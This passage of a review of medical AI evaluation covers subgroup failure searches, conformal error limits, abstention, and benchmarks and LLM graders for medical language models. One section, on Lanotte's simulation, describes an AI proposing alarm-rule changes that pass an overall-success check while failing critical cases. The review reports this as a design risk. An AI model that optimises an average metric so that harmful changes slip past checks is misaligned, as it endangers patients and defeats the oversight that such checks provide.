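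4. Describe that subset with short rules. A second algorithm learns to distinguish its members from other patients, using rules that combine up to three features. It builds many decision trees and keeps the rules that recur across them, so that a different sample of patients would be likely to produce similar rules.
5. Test each rule as a group. AFISP keeps a group if its AUC is significantly below the minimum after a correction for multiple testing, and if its average loss is also higher by a set margin.

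The output was 13 groups, including these:

| Group | Patients | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 groups combined two features, so testing one feature at a time would not have isolated them. Many of them overlapped, and eight involved nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure.

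A low AUC within a group does not necessarily mean that the model misses more of that group's patients. Across a whole hospital, many of the pairs used to calculate AUC match a dying patient with someone who is barely ill, and those pairs are easy to rank. Patients with sepsis are nearly all very ill, so they are harder to rank, even with a good model. Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend also analyzing the alerts themselves to find groups for whom the system fails to alert or alerts too often.

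They also tested whether more data would help the group with the lowest AUC. Adding training patients from that group, up to 2,000, raised its AUC to about the level of many of the other 12 groups. The AUC for all patients rose as well.

An exhaustive search is more thorough but produces far more groups to review. Slice Finder, an earlier program, checked all 34,716 groups that could be defined by one or two features and flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP had found. Most of the 748 resembled at least one of the 13. Slice Finder also becomes much slower as the number of features grows.

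### Clustering images

Rules require recorded variables, and many images come with few. Software can instead cluster the images by a network's internal representation of them, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied this approach to the model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records.

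The researchers grouped images into 15 clusters using the model's predictions and features from CLIP, a general network trained on ordinary pictures paired with text. They formed the clusters on one set of about 22,000 images, then assigned 22,281 other images to them and measured the model's performance in each cluster. Using separate images for the two steps guards against mistaking chance differences for real performance gaps.

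Performance varied more across the clusters than across groups defined by recorded features such as age, race and body mass. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded groups. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60%. The researchers conclude that clustering exposes gaps that the usual analysis misses.

Part of this spread comes from the method. Because the clustering uses the model's predictions, it can put images that the model classifies as positive into one cluster and those it classifies as negative into others. In the cluster with the lowest accuracy, the model classified nearly every image as positive, which gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The cluster's accuracy of 61% is therefore roughly the share of those positive classifications that were correct. The researchers found no recorded feature that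 explained the cluster. It was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images, but sorting images by score tends to lower the AUC within a cluster.

Cluster descriptions can also mislead. The model had a sensitivity of 10% in one cluster, which contained a high proportion of men and of patients with a high body mass. The researchers suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But sensitivity was 48% among all men in the test set and 47% among patients with a body mass index above 40, about the same as the overall 47%. The study does not report sensitivity for men with a high body mass, so it is unclear whether the suggested rule would catch the patients the model misses.

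Clustering can still help a reviewer find a meaningful feature that the dataset does not label. In the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy, 76%, the researchers repeatedly saw pacemakers, which had no labels in the main dataset. After they retrained the model to do better on this cluster, its balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

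An earlier study of the same approach, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), found a more striking failure region, a cluster of 738 images (721 of them negative) in which the model was right only 5% of the time. The model raised about 700 false alarms on images that the software had grouped as similar.

### How reliable the search tools are

Researchers can test a search tool by planting a failure and checking whether the tool finds it. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated patients with ten yes-or-no features and corrupted the outcomes in a group defined by two of them. Even with so few features to search, AFISP found the group only 83% of the time over 50 runs of 10,000 cases each. Slice Finder found it 95% of the time, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.073).

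In the chest X-ray clustering study, researchers planted two visual cues, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, mostly on images of enlarged hearts. The model learned to rely on them. The clustering then separated the images with neither cue, either one, or both. This shows clustering can find strong cues, but a faint fracture or a subtle change in tissue would be a harder test.

The scoring of such tests can also flatter a tool. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces another search method, uses a common score called Precision@10. For each planted group i and each group j that the tool found, let P₁₀(i, j) be the share of the ten most typical members of j that belong to i. With k planted groups, the score is

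Precision@10 = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ P₁₀(i, j)

A tool can get a perfect score with ten correct images per planted group, even if the rest of each matching group is wrong. *CB-SLICE* therefore also reports how much of each planted group its match contains. But both measures use only the best match, so returning dozens of meaningless groups as well doesn't lower a tool's scores, even though someone in a hospital would have to review them all.

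Real data comes with no list of correct subgroups to check against, and the results depend on the tool's settings. When the chest X-ray researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were about as large but the clusters were different. Four of the new clusters were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of the originals. A developer who runs one tool once will therefore see only some of the possible groupings.

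### Groups that cannot be confirmed, explained or found

Some of the weak groups that a search finds will look weak only by chance in that sample. AFISP corrects for testing many rules, but in the example it used the same hospital stays to find the groups and to measure the model's performance on them. The largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller ones could shrink on new patients, and the team had no data from outside the hospital network to check this.

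Other groups may be real but have no identifiable clinical meaning. Two of the X-ray clusters had many images with support devices and no other clear feature, yet the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) criticizes existing tools because they produce groups that doctors cannot interpret, and proposes tying each group to features that a person can check. Naming the features may not be enough, however. In the 2025 clustering study, clusters of skin-lesion images matched the lesions' size and colour, but dividing the images by those features did not reproduce the gaps in performance.

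An unexplained cluster can still be useful. The software can assign a new image to a cluster without knowing the diagnosis, so a hospital could send a specialist every image from a cluster on which the software performs poorly. But the maker could not easily exclude such a cluster from the software's intended use, because a doctor reading the label could not tell which patients were excluded.

Clustering a network's features may also miss failures caused by how a scanner produced the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation. The features may therefore barely reflect a change in image acquisition, even when that change makes the network's predictions worse, and clustering them would not separate the affected images.

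No method can find a failure among patients who are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on patients with HIV. If the evaluation set includes few or none of these patients, AFISP will not find the problem. The only way to notice the omission is to compare the patients in the test set with the patients the model is intended for. Homeyer and colleagues recommend doing this while the data are still being collected.

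## Error limits that hold for groups and for single cases

To protect patients in a group where the model performs poorly, a developer can retrain the model, or keep it and set its threshold so that the group's errors stay under a limit. Conformal calibration, also called conformal prediction, is a family of methods for choosing such thresholds. It works with any model and assumes little about the data, but its basic guarantee holds only on average.

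### How conformal calibration works

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the simplest version with a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor gives a range that should be right 95% of the time.

1. Split the past patients into two sets and fit a model to the first. Any kind of model will do.
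2. Use the model to predict the outcome for each of the n patients in the second set, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. With 99 patients and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, give the range from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

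The range is wrong only if the model's error for the new patient is larger than q. Adding this error to the 99 calibration errors gives 100 errors. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. A poor model's ranges are also right 95% of the time, but they are wider because its errors are larger. The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that any of the 100 patients could equally well have been the new one. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption.

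The same method works for yes-or-no decisions. To confirm at most 10% of inadequate surgical videos, a developer sorts the scores of the inadequate calibration videos and sets the threshold about nine tenths of the way up the list.

This is a marginal guarantee, because the 95% is an average over all the patients who might arrive. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients. The bound on group error rates allows this if patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, where standard calibration met its target overall but fell short in several clinically important groups.

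### Why no method can promise this to every patient

Patients would prefer a conditional guarantee, one that holds for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about how outcomes depend on patients' features, a result that Barber and colleagues restate. When features vary continuously, any method that gives the guarantee without such assumptions must produce ranges of infinite average length. This is because no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the data alone cannot rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at the new patient's values.

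Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of patients, including subgroups nobody has thought of. A crude method lowers the overall error rate from α to αδ. The same bound then keeps the error rate of every such group at or below αδ / δ = α. For a 5% limit and groups of at least 10%, every patient would get a 99.5% range, which is usually much wider than a 95% one. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it must meet this guarantee for every distribution of patients.

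These results rule out a guarantee that needs no assumptions, but a model can still make good predictions for individuals. For example, if outcomes vary smoothly between similar patients, some methods approach conditional coverage as data grows. The developer has to defend that assumption, and the guarantee is only approximate for any real dataset.

### Groups chosen in advance

Useful guarantees become possible once the developer lists the groups to protect. The simplest approach, called Mondrian calibration, computes a separate q for each group, so a man under 25 gets a range based on the errors for other men under 25. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this requires groups that do not overlap, but a patient can be both over 80 and scanned on a portable machine. Barber and colleagues handle overlap by computing q for every listed group the patient belongs to and using the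 largest. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that guarantees coverage in each listed group, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends such guarantees to groups defined partly by the outcome.

All of this requires data from every group. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration patients in a group, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the range becomes infinite, which is useless but not misleading. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, found a more dangerous failure, in which a version of separate calibration gave one rare group ranges that were as narrow as a fifth of the pooled width and failed to cover the group. The study's remedy keeps the pooled width as a minimum, so group calibration can widen a range but never narrow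 it.

### Surgical videos on which experts disagree

Mondrian calibration also requires knowing which group a new patient belongs to. In the gallbladder study by Xiang and colleagues, the group that most needs protection is the disputed videos, which are defined by a split vote among three experts. That vote is not available during surgery.

The study used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each covering the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. The software scores the view every second and confirms it once the score has stayed above a threshold for three seconds.

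Xiang and colleagues proved that, under a simplified model of how panels vote, standard calibration, which holds only the average error rate at 10%, becomes less safe for disputed videos as the recogniser improves. Suppose 8 of the 20 experts would pass one video and 2 of the 20 would pass another. Whether a rejected video counts as disputed depends on which three experts rated it. If a randomly chosen panel rejects the first video, there is a 71% chance that one member voted to pass it, compared with 27% for the second. Disputed videos therefore tend to have more support among the experts as a whole than other rejected videos.

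A recogniser that has learned to match expert judgement will give higher scores to inadequate videos that experts dispute than to those almost no expert would pass. The threshold lets through the 10% of inadequate videos with the highest scores, so a large share of these errors are disputed videos. A poor recogniser's errors are spread more evenly across disputed and clearly inadequate videos.

The effect also follows from the weighted sum. In the training set, 27% of inadequate videos were disputed, so

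0.10 = 0.27 × (error rate on disputed videos) + 0.73 × (error rate on clear ones)

Calibration keeps the total error rate at 10%, so if a better recogniser halves the rate on clear videos from 6% to 3%, the rate on disputed videos must rise from 21% to 29%. Even perfect knowledge of what the 20 experts think would not prevent this, because among all rules with the same average error rate, the one that confirms the largest number of adequate videos also confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

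The evidence from actual recognisers is weaker than the proof. Across 11 of them, higher accuracy went with more false confirmations of disputed videos (rank correlation 0.89), but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. Of the two recognisers in the final test, the less accurate one wrongly confirmed more disputed videos (12 of 39, against 8 of 39). This result is consistent with the theorem, which compares a recogniser only with noisier versions of itself, but it means that a hospital choosing between two products cannot assume that the more accurate one is worse on disputed cases.

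A sceptic could also ask whether these confirmations are errors, since the software may be agreeing with most experts against an unrepresentative panel of three. Xiang and colleagues estimate that, for a recogniser about as accurate as theirs, 56% of the disputed videos it confirms would also fail a majority vote of the whole pool. For an ideal recogniser, the figure would be 23%. Most of today's false confirmations would then be real mistakes, while those of a much better system would mostly reflect disagreement among experts. Both estimates depend on a fitted model, because three votes per video are little evidence of how the other 17 experts would vote. The test results do give some reason for concern, because all eight disputed videos that the main recogniser wrongly confirmed lacked a required criterion. In five of them, the missing criterion was that exactly two structures enter the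 gallbladder, which is the one most directly tied to cutting the wrong duct.

### What it costs to protect the disputed videos

Xiang and colleagues' alternative, certified confirmation, starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, the software counts the false confirmations in every protected group of calibration videos. It then calculates the probability of seeing that few if the group's true rate were 10%, and stops before this probability exceeds 10% for any group. With 135 disputed calibration videos, this allows at most 8 false confirmations, or 6%. The observed rate must be this far below 10% to give 90% confidence with this many cases.

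The protected groups are all inadequate videos, the disputed ones, and those from six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. The rule also limits premature confirmations, which come before the experts could see an adequate view. It sets a single threshold for every video, so the developer needs the experts' votes to calibrate it, but the surgeon can use it without them during the operation.

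The researchers fixed the software and thresholds before downloading the test labels, then ran the 300-video test once. The main recogniser gave these results:

| | Standard calibration | Certified confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| All inadequate videos wrongly confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Clearly inadequate videos wrongly confirmed | 17 of 199 | 5 of 199 |
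| Adequate videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 | 6 of 62 |
| Confirmations that were wrong | 25 of 54 | 7 of 15 |

Standard calibration had an overall error rate of 10.5%, close to its 10% target. Certified confirmation reduced the error rate for disputed videos from 21% to 5%. With only 39 disputed videos, the 95% upper bound is 15%, so the result is consistent with the 10% limit but does not prove that the system meets it.

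In exchange, the share of adequate videos confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%. Nearly all of this drop came from the limit on disputed videos. On the development videos, limiting only the overall error rate left timely confirmation at 33%, and adding the limit for disputed videos cut it to 11%. The recogniser restricts how many adequate videos can be confirmed, because it often gives disputed and adequate videos similar scores. No threshold could have confirmed more than 24% of the adequate test videos while keeping the error rate on disputed videos within 10%. Once disputed videos have their own limit, a more accurate recogniser would no longer add errors on them and could confirm more adequate videos.

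Nearly half the confirmations were wrong under either rule. The 10% limits apply to inadequate videos and do not control the positive predictive value, which was low because only 21% of the test videos were adequate. Xiang and colleagues also tried to limit the share of confirmations that are wrong, but could not certify even a 30% limit. They regard a confirmation as advice that should prompt surgeons to check for themselves, not as permission to clip.

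A less strict rule applies ordinary conformal calibration to each group and uses the strictest of the resulting thresholds. In the test, it wrongly confirmed 2 of 39 disputed videos, the same number as certified confirmation, but it confirmed 11 adequate videos on time instead of 6. However, it keeps each group within its limit only on average across possible calibration sets. When the researchers redrew the calibration set 1,000 times, this rule broke at least one limit in 32% of the draws, compared with 1.6% for certified confirmation. A hospital uses only one calibrated system, so the stronger guarantee has some value, but perhaps not enough to justify losing about half of an already small number of useful confirmations.

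The guarantee also assumes that future videos are independent draws from the same population as the calibration videos. In the test set, 16% of inadequate videos were disputed, compared with 27% in training, and videos from the same hospital are not independent. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the system as tested. As a check, the researchers left each vendor and country out of calibration in turn. Certified confirmation wrongly confirmed 5% of the disputed videos in the omitted groups, compared with 21% for standard calibration. No surgeon has used the software, and no dataset of these videos records injuries, so the software's effect on patients is unknown.

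### When the average passes and the critical cases fail

High confidence in an average does not help if the average is the wrong quantity to test. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) simulates an AI system that proposes changes to monitoring rules, such as how quickly staff must respond to an alarm. A statistical check then determines whether each change is adopted. The protected core is the set of cases the designer has marked as critical.

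In one experiment, every response to a critical case failed and every other response succeeded. When critical cases made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, overall success was 95% to 99%, above the required 90%. At each share, the change passed a check on the overall rate in all 200 runs but never passed a check that also tested the critical cases. In a simulated ward with 30,000 alarms, the proposed rule succeeded for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones, and it again passed only the overall check.

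Lanotte built the failure into the simulation, so these results illustrate the arithmetic but do not show how often real systems fail this way. However, the AI had no access to the success rate for critical cases, so it could propose a dangerous change just by optimising the overall rate.

The simulation is more informative about the drawbacks of Lanotte's method, which needs 928 critical cases without a failure to show 90% success. If 1% of alarms are critical, collecting that many cases takes about 92,800 alarms on average. A single test at the same confidence would need only 42 critical cases by the zero-failure formula. Lanotte's method needs more because it allows a check after every new case and uses a conservative bound. It can also block acceptable changes. When the true success rate for critical cases was 92%, the stricter check approved none of 100 runs within the simulated period.

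### Answering only the confident cases

A system can also reduce its errors by abstaining, which means answering only when its confidence is above a threshold and referring other cases to a clinician. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how many answers a hospital could accept this way under a certified error limit, meaning there was 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers was within the limit. They tested five general-purpose models that answer questions about medical images, with nine ways of estimating the models' confidence.

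With an error limit of 20%, the best single threshold for all five models accepted 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology scans. No threshold qualified on a set of pathology questions. Training a confidence estimator on local questions helped: with 500 labelled SLAKE questions for training and another 500 for certification, one estimator's accepted share rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. But at a limit of 10%, none of the 77 pooled combinations in the main comparison could be certified, and at 5% nothing could.

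The pooled figures are a hard test because the same threshold was applied to models whose accuracy ranged from 31% to 72%. A hospital would normally certify only the model it uses. For the best single model, 70% of SLAKE answers could be accepted at the 20% error limit, and 27% at the 10% limit. But a 20% limit allows one in five accepted answers to be wrong, and the researchers do not suggest that this would be acceptable in a clinic.

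Skipping the certificate is worse. Choosing the most permissive threshold with at most 20% errors on the labelled questions led to an error rate above 20% on new questions in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds. Correlated cases were a problem here too. Treating five models' answers to the same question as independent would have more than quadrupled one estimator's certified share, at a threshold that broke the limit on new questions. Even a valid certificate is marginal, meaning that it limits the error rate across all accepted answers but not for a particular kind of question, and gives no assurance about any single answer.

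### Abstention can widen the gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied how abstaining affects a model's accuracy on different groups. On five datasets of images and text, average accuracy rose as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model abstained on half of these cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

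Abstention works when a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong about patients who lack the cue. Suppose it is right about 60 of 100 such patients and wrong about 40. If it abstains on 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, 30 of each remain, and its accuracy on this group falls from 60% to 50%. Jones and colleagues saw such a decline on a dataset of faces. On chest X-rays, where models can miss fluid around the lungs in patients without a tube or other device, accuracy in the worst group rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others.

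They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. Training models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention largely solved the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This training method requires group labels, so it cannot protect groups missing from the labels.

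A model can also disadvantage a group by being uncertain about its members too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. Members of these groups would then get less of any benefit from the AI, and their safety would depend more on the unaided clinician.

### What happens after a referral

Referring a case does not make its risk disappear. If the system answers a share c of cases, then

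Overall error rate = c × (error rate on answered cases) + (1 − c) × (clinicians' error rate on referred cases)

A developer can measure the first term on a test set, but measuring the second requires clinicians. Their usual error rate is probably too low an estimate, because the referred cases are likely to be harder than average.

Abstaining can also change what clinicians do. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using a system that could report several conditions at once. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow an AI system even when it is wrong, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. The study suggests that they may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The negative effect appeared only among clinicians with no previous experience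 of AI, though other differences between the two groups could explain that. Training might help, since the researchers were unsure whether every participant understood what abstention meant.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact about the patient from handing the case to a clinician, two responses to uncertainty that earlier tests of medical language models had treated as one. Studies it reviews found that models good at diagnosis do not necessarily abstain when they should, and that they often answer even when abstaining is an explicit option. A test of diagnostic accuracy therefore cannot replace a test of referral.

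### Checking each patient against the training data

Abstention usually relies on the model's own confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by the US health-policy organisation Paragon Health Institute, proposes a voluntary check called Digital Similarity Analysis, which does not depend on the model's output. Before a doctor uses a device, separate software would compare the patient's image with the images used to train and test the device. If the image is an outlier, the doctor could choose not to use the device, confirm the result another way, or use the result with less confidence.

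The proposal addresses a weakness of demographic summaries. A patient can belong to a well-represented age group and still have an unusual image, perhaps because of the scanner or the technician's choices. A device may also work well for a patient whose demographic group is rare in the training data. The comparison would combine several scores, giving more weight to similarity with the test images because the maker checked the device on those images. The maker would not have to publish its data.

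Paragon acknowledges that an outlier flag does not predict failure, and that researchers still need experiments to determine how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. The absence of a flag does not guarantee a correct result either, because a new image can closely resemble test images that the device got wrong. The network that missed collapsed lungs without chest drains had trained on images from the same collection as its test set, where a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain, so a similarity check would probably have passed those patients.

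A more useful check would report the device's error rate on the test images most like the patient's. This is still a group limit, applied to a group of similar patients, and Barber and colleagues' results show how much data it could take. If each patient is described by more than about twice as many numbers as there are cases, a guarantee for every group of similar patients above a given size is no better than the crude method of tightening the limit for everyone. An image of 500 by 500 pixels contains 250,000 numbers, so comparing raw pixels would require at least 125,000 cases before such a guarantee could do better. A developer would first have to reduce the image to a few features, and the check would miss any difference those features left out.

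## General-purpose language models used for many medical tasks

A chest X-ray classifier receives one kind of image and answers a fixed list of questions, whereas a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accepts whatever a person types and replies in free text. The same LLM can simplify a leaflet, draft a discharge note, calculate a dose or advise a parent whether to call an ambulance. Its average score is still a weighted sum, but over tasks instead of patient groups, and is an even weaker guide to safety than the classifier's average.

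Some tasks are much more dangerous to get wrong than others. A model that gets 99% of 900 plain-language explanations and 70% of 100 drug doses right scores 96.1% overall, even though 30 of its doses are wrong.

The designers of a language-model benchmark also have to choose how much weight each task gets, whereas a hospital can count how many of its X-rays come from a portable scanner. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 recent models, gives equal weight to five medical benchmarks. One has 525 questions from clinicians and another has 22 computing tasks from medical research, so each computing task counts about 24 times as much as a clinician's question.

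A larger test set would not solve this, because people can ask a general model anything, in any words, and nobody can randomly sample uses that do not exist yet. The zero-failure bound holds only for questions from the same source as the test, and existing tests draw on narrow sources. Of the 388 candidate medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* collected, 88% included English and only 79 (20%) involved several rounds of conversation. It kept five of them, and none of the five focuses mainly on help for patients and the public.

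### Results broken down by task

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the reply. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists emergency referrals and context-seeking (asking for missing details) among the benchmark's seven themes. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies and in seeking context.

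*InclusionMed* used *HealthBench Professional* instead of its predecessor, HealthBench, because HealthBench distinguished poorly between the models tested. HealthBench Professional covers three kinds of work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. The table shows the HealthBench Professional scores, out of 100, for the ten models with the highest overall InclusionMed scores.

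| Kind of expertise | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 47.6 | 64.6 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 38.5 | 63.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6 | 56.3 |

The scoring gives partial credit, and OpenAI chose the questions partly because its own models found them hard, so a score of 47 for calculation does not mean that 53% of doses would be wrong in a clinic.

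DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth of the 22 models overall but had the lowest safety and ethics score in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 48.9 overall, just behind Gemini 4 Argon's 49.1, but on psychiatry questions Opus scored 64.6 and Fable 45.4. The published comparison gives no confidence intervals for these categories, so chance may explain part of that gap, but a psychiatric clinic would want to investigate it before choosing between them.

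MedHELM, a project led from Stanford University, started from a list of tasks that health workers do. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (*MedHELM*, 2025) defined the 121 tasks, in five categories, with help from 29 clinicians. The Nature Medicine version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), tests nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 37 benchmarks. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for patient communication, 0.63 to 0.77 for clinical decision support, and 0.53 to 0.63 for administration.

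Some of this spread may come from how answers are scored. MedHELM uses ratings for free-text answers but requires an exact match for many structured ones, and partly right answers score better under ratings. HealthBench Professional uses rubrics throughout, and scores were still much higher for patient communication than for calculation, so the scoring method is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The categories are also still broad, and 15 of MedHELM's 22 subcategories rely on a single benchmark.

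Other 2026 benchmarks show similarly uneven results. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), models averaged 57.3% on discharge planning and 67.1% on medication safety. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best score on BRIDGE was 44.8%.

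A benchmark can also measure potential harm directly. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that on the NOHARM benchmark, 8.9% of responses from the best model, GPT-5.5, had potential for severe harm, compared with 24.5% from the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. These rates are more relevant to a safety claim than a general quality score is. But NOHARM has only 100 clinical cases, so a rate of 9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. The cases may also differ from the questions the public asks chatbots.

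### Language models as graders

Having doctors read thousands of free-text answers is expensive, so these benchmarks often use other language models as graders. GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench, according to BiopharmaTrend. MedHELM uses a jury of three models, each of which rates an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The final score is the mean of the nine ratings. An answer that every juror rates 1 for accuracy but 5 for completeness and clarity therefore scores 3.7, the same as an answer that every juror rates 4 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 4 for clarity.

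Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's ratings of 56 answers with clinicians' ratings. They measured agreement using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, and averaged 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. They conclude that the jury is a valid substitute for clinicians.

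The evidence for that is weak. The 95% interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and a much simpler program, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer, reached 0.44. The comparison with clinicians also favours the jury. The jury's figure measures agreement between the jury's average and the clinicians' average, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement between individuals, and averaging removes some of the random variation that lowers agreement. All three jurors were also among the nine models being graded.

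For a safety claim, it also matters which mistakes the grader makes. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers 5% of the time, and the grader passes 30% of those but wrongly fails 2% of the good answers. The measured error rate is

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.054

This is close to the true rate, but the grader missed almost a third of the dangerous answers, and more than a third of the answers it failed were good. A developer who checks only the overall rate would think the grader was accurate. Clinicians therefore need to review a sample of the answers the grader passed, especially on dangerous tasks. This is a practical concern, since *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 19 studies that used AI graders for diagnosis and screening.

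Graders can also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *InclusionMed* notes that an answer's length can influence automated grading, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

### Being right every time

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. A single-try score averages over this variation. Consistency is a separate measure, the share of questions the model gets right on every try.

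Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured it for 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times. If a model was right c times out of six, the chance that four of its answers, picked at random, are all right is

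C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, so a single-try score of 83% becomes 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 86% when they had to get all 16 tries right. The stricter measure also separated models with similar scores on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

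GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions on every try. Its single-try score was 97.8%, so if its errors were independent, it would have answered about 70% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. It did so for 92.4%. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model always got wrong and half to questions it sometimes got right. One try is enough to reveal a question that a model always gets wrong, but finding intermittent failures takes repeated tries, because a model that fails a question one time in six will pass a single try 83% of the time.

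These results do not give an error rate for medicine, because the questions are not medical and the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. On the original question in each family, individual volunteers working without tools were right 91% of the time, but the study did not test them repeatedly. The study's main lesson for medicine is that a high score on single attempts does not show that a model will give the same correct answer for the next patient with the same problem.

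Small errors also add up when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, a task with k steps succeeds with probability s^k. At 98% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time for the whole task to succeed 98% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent, and a clinician may catch an error, so the 67% figure is an illustration of the effect rather than a prediction.

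PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, tests a model on 100 cases in a simulated records system and counts a case as a success only if every checkpoint passes. The top ten models failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, or 14%. If those failures were independent, a case with seven checkpoints would succeed only 36% of the time.

### When the question lacks needed information

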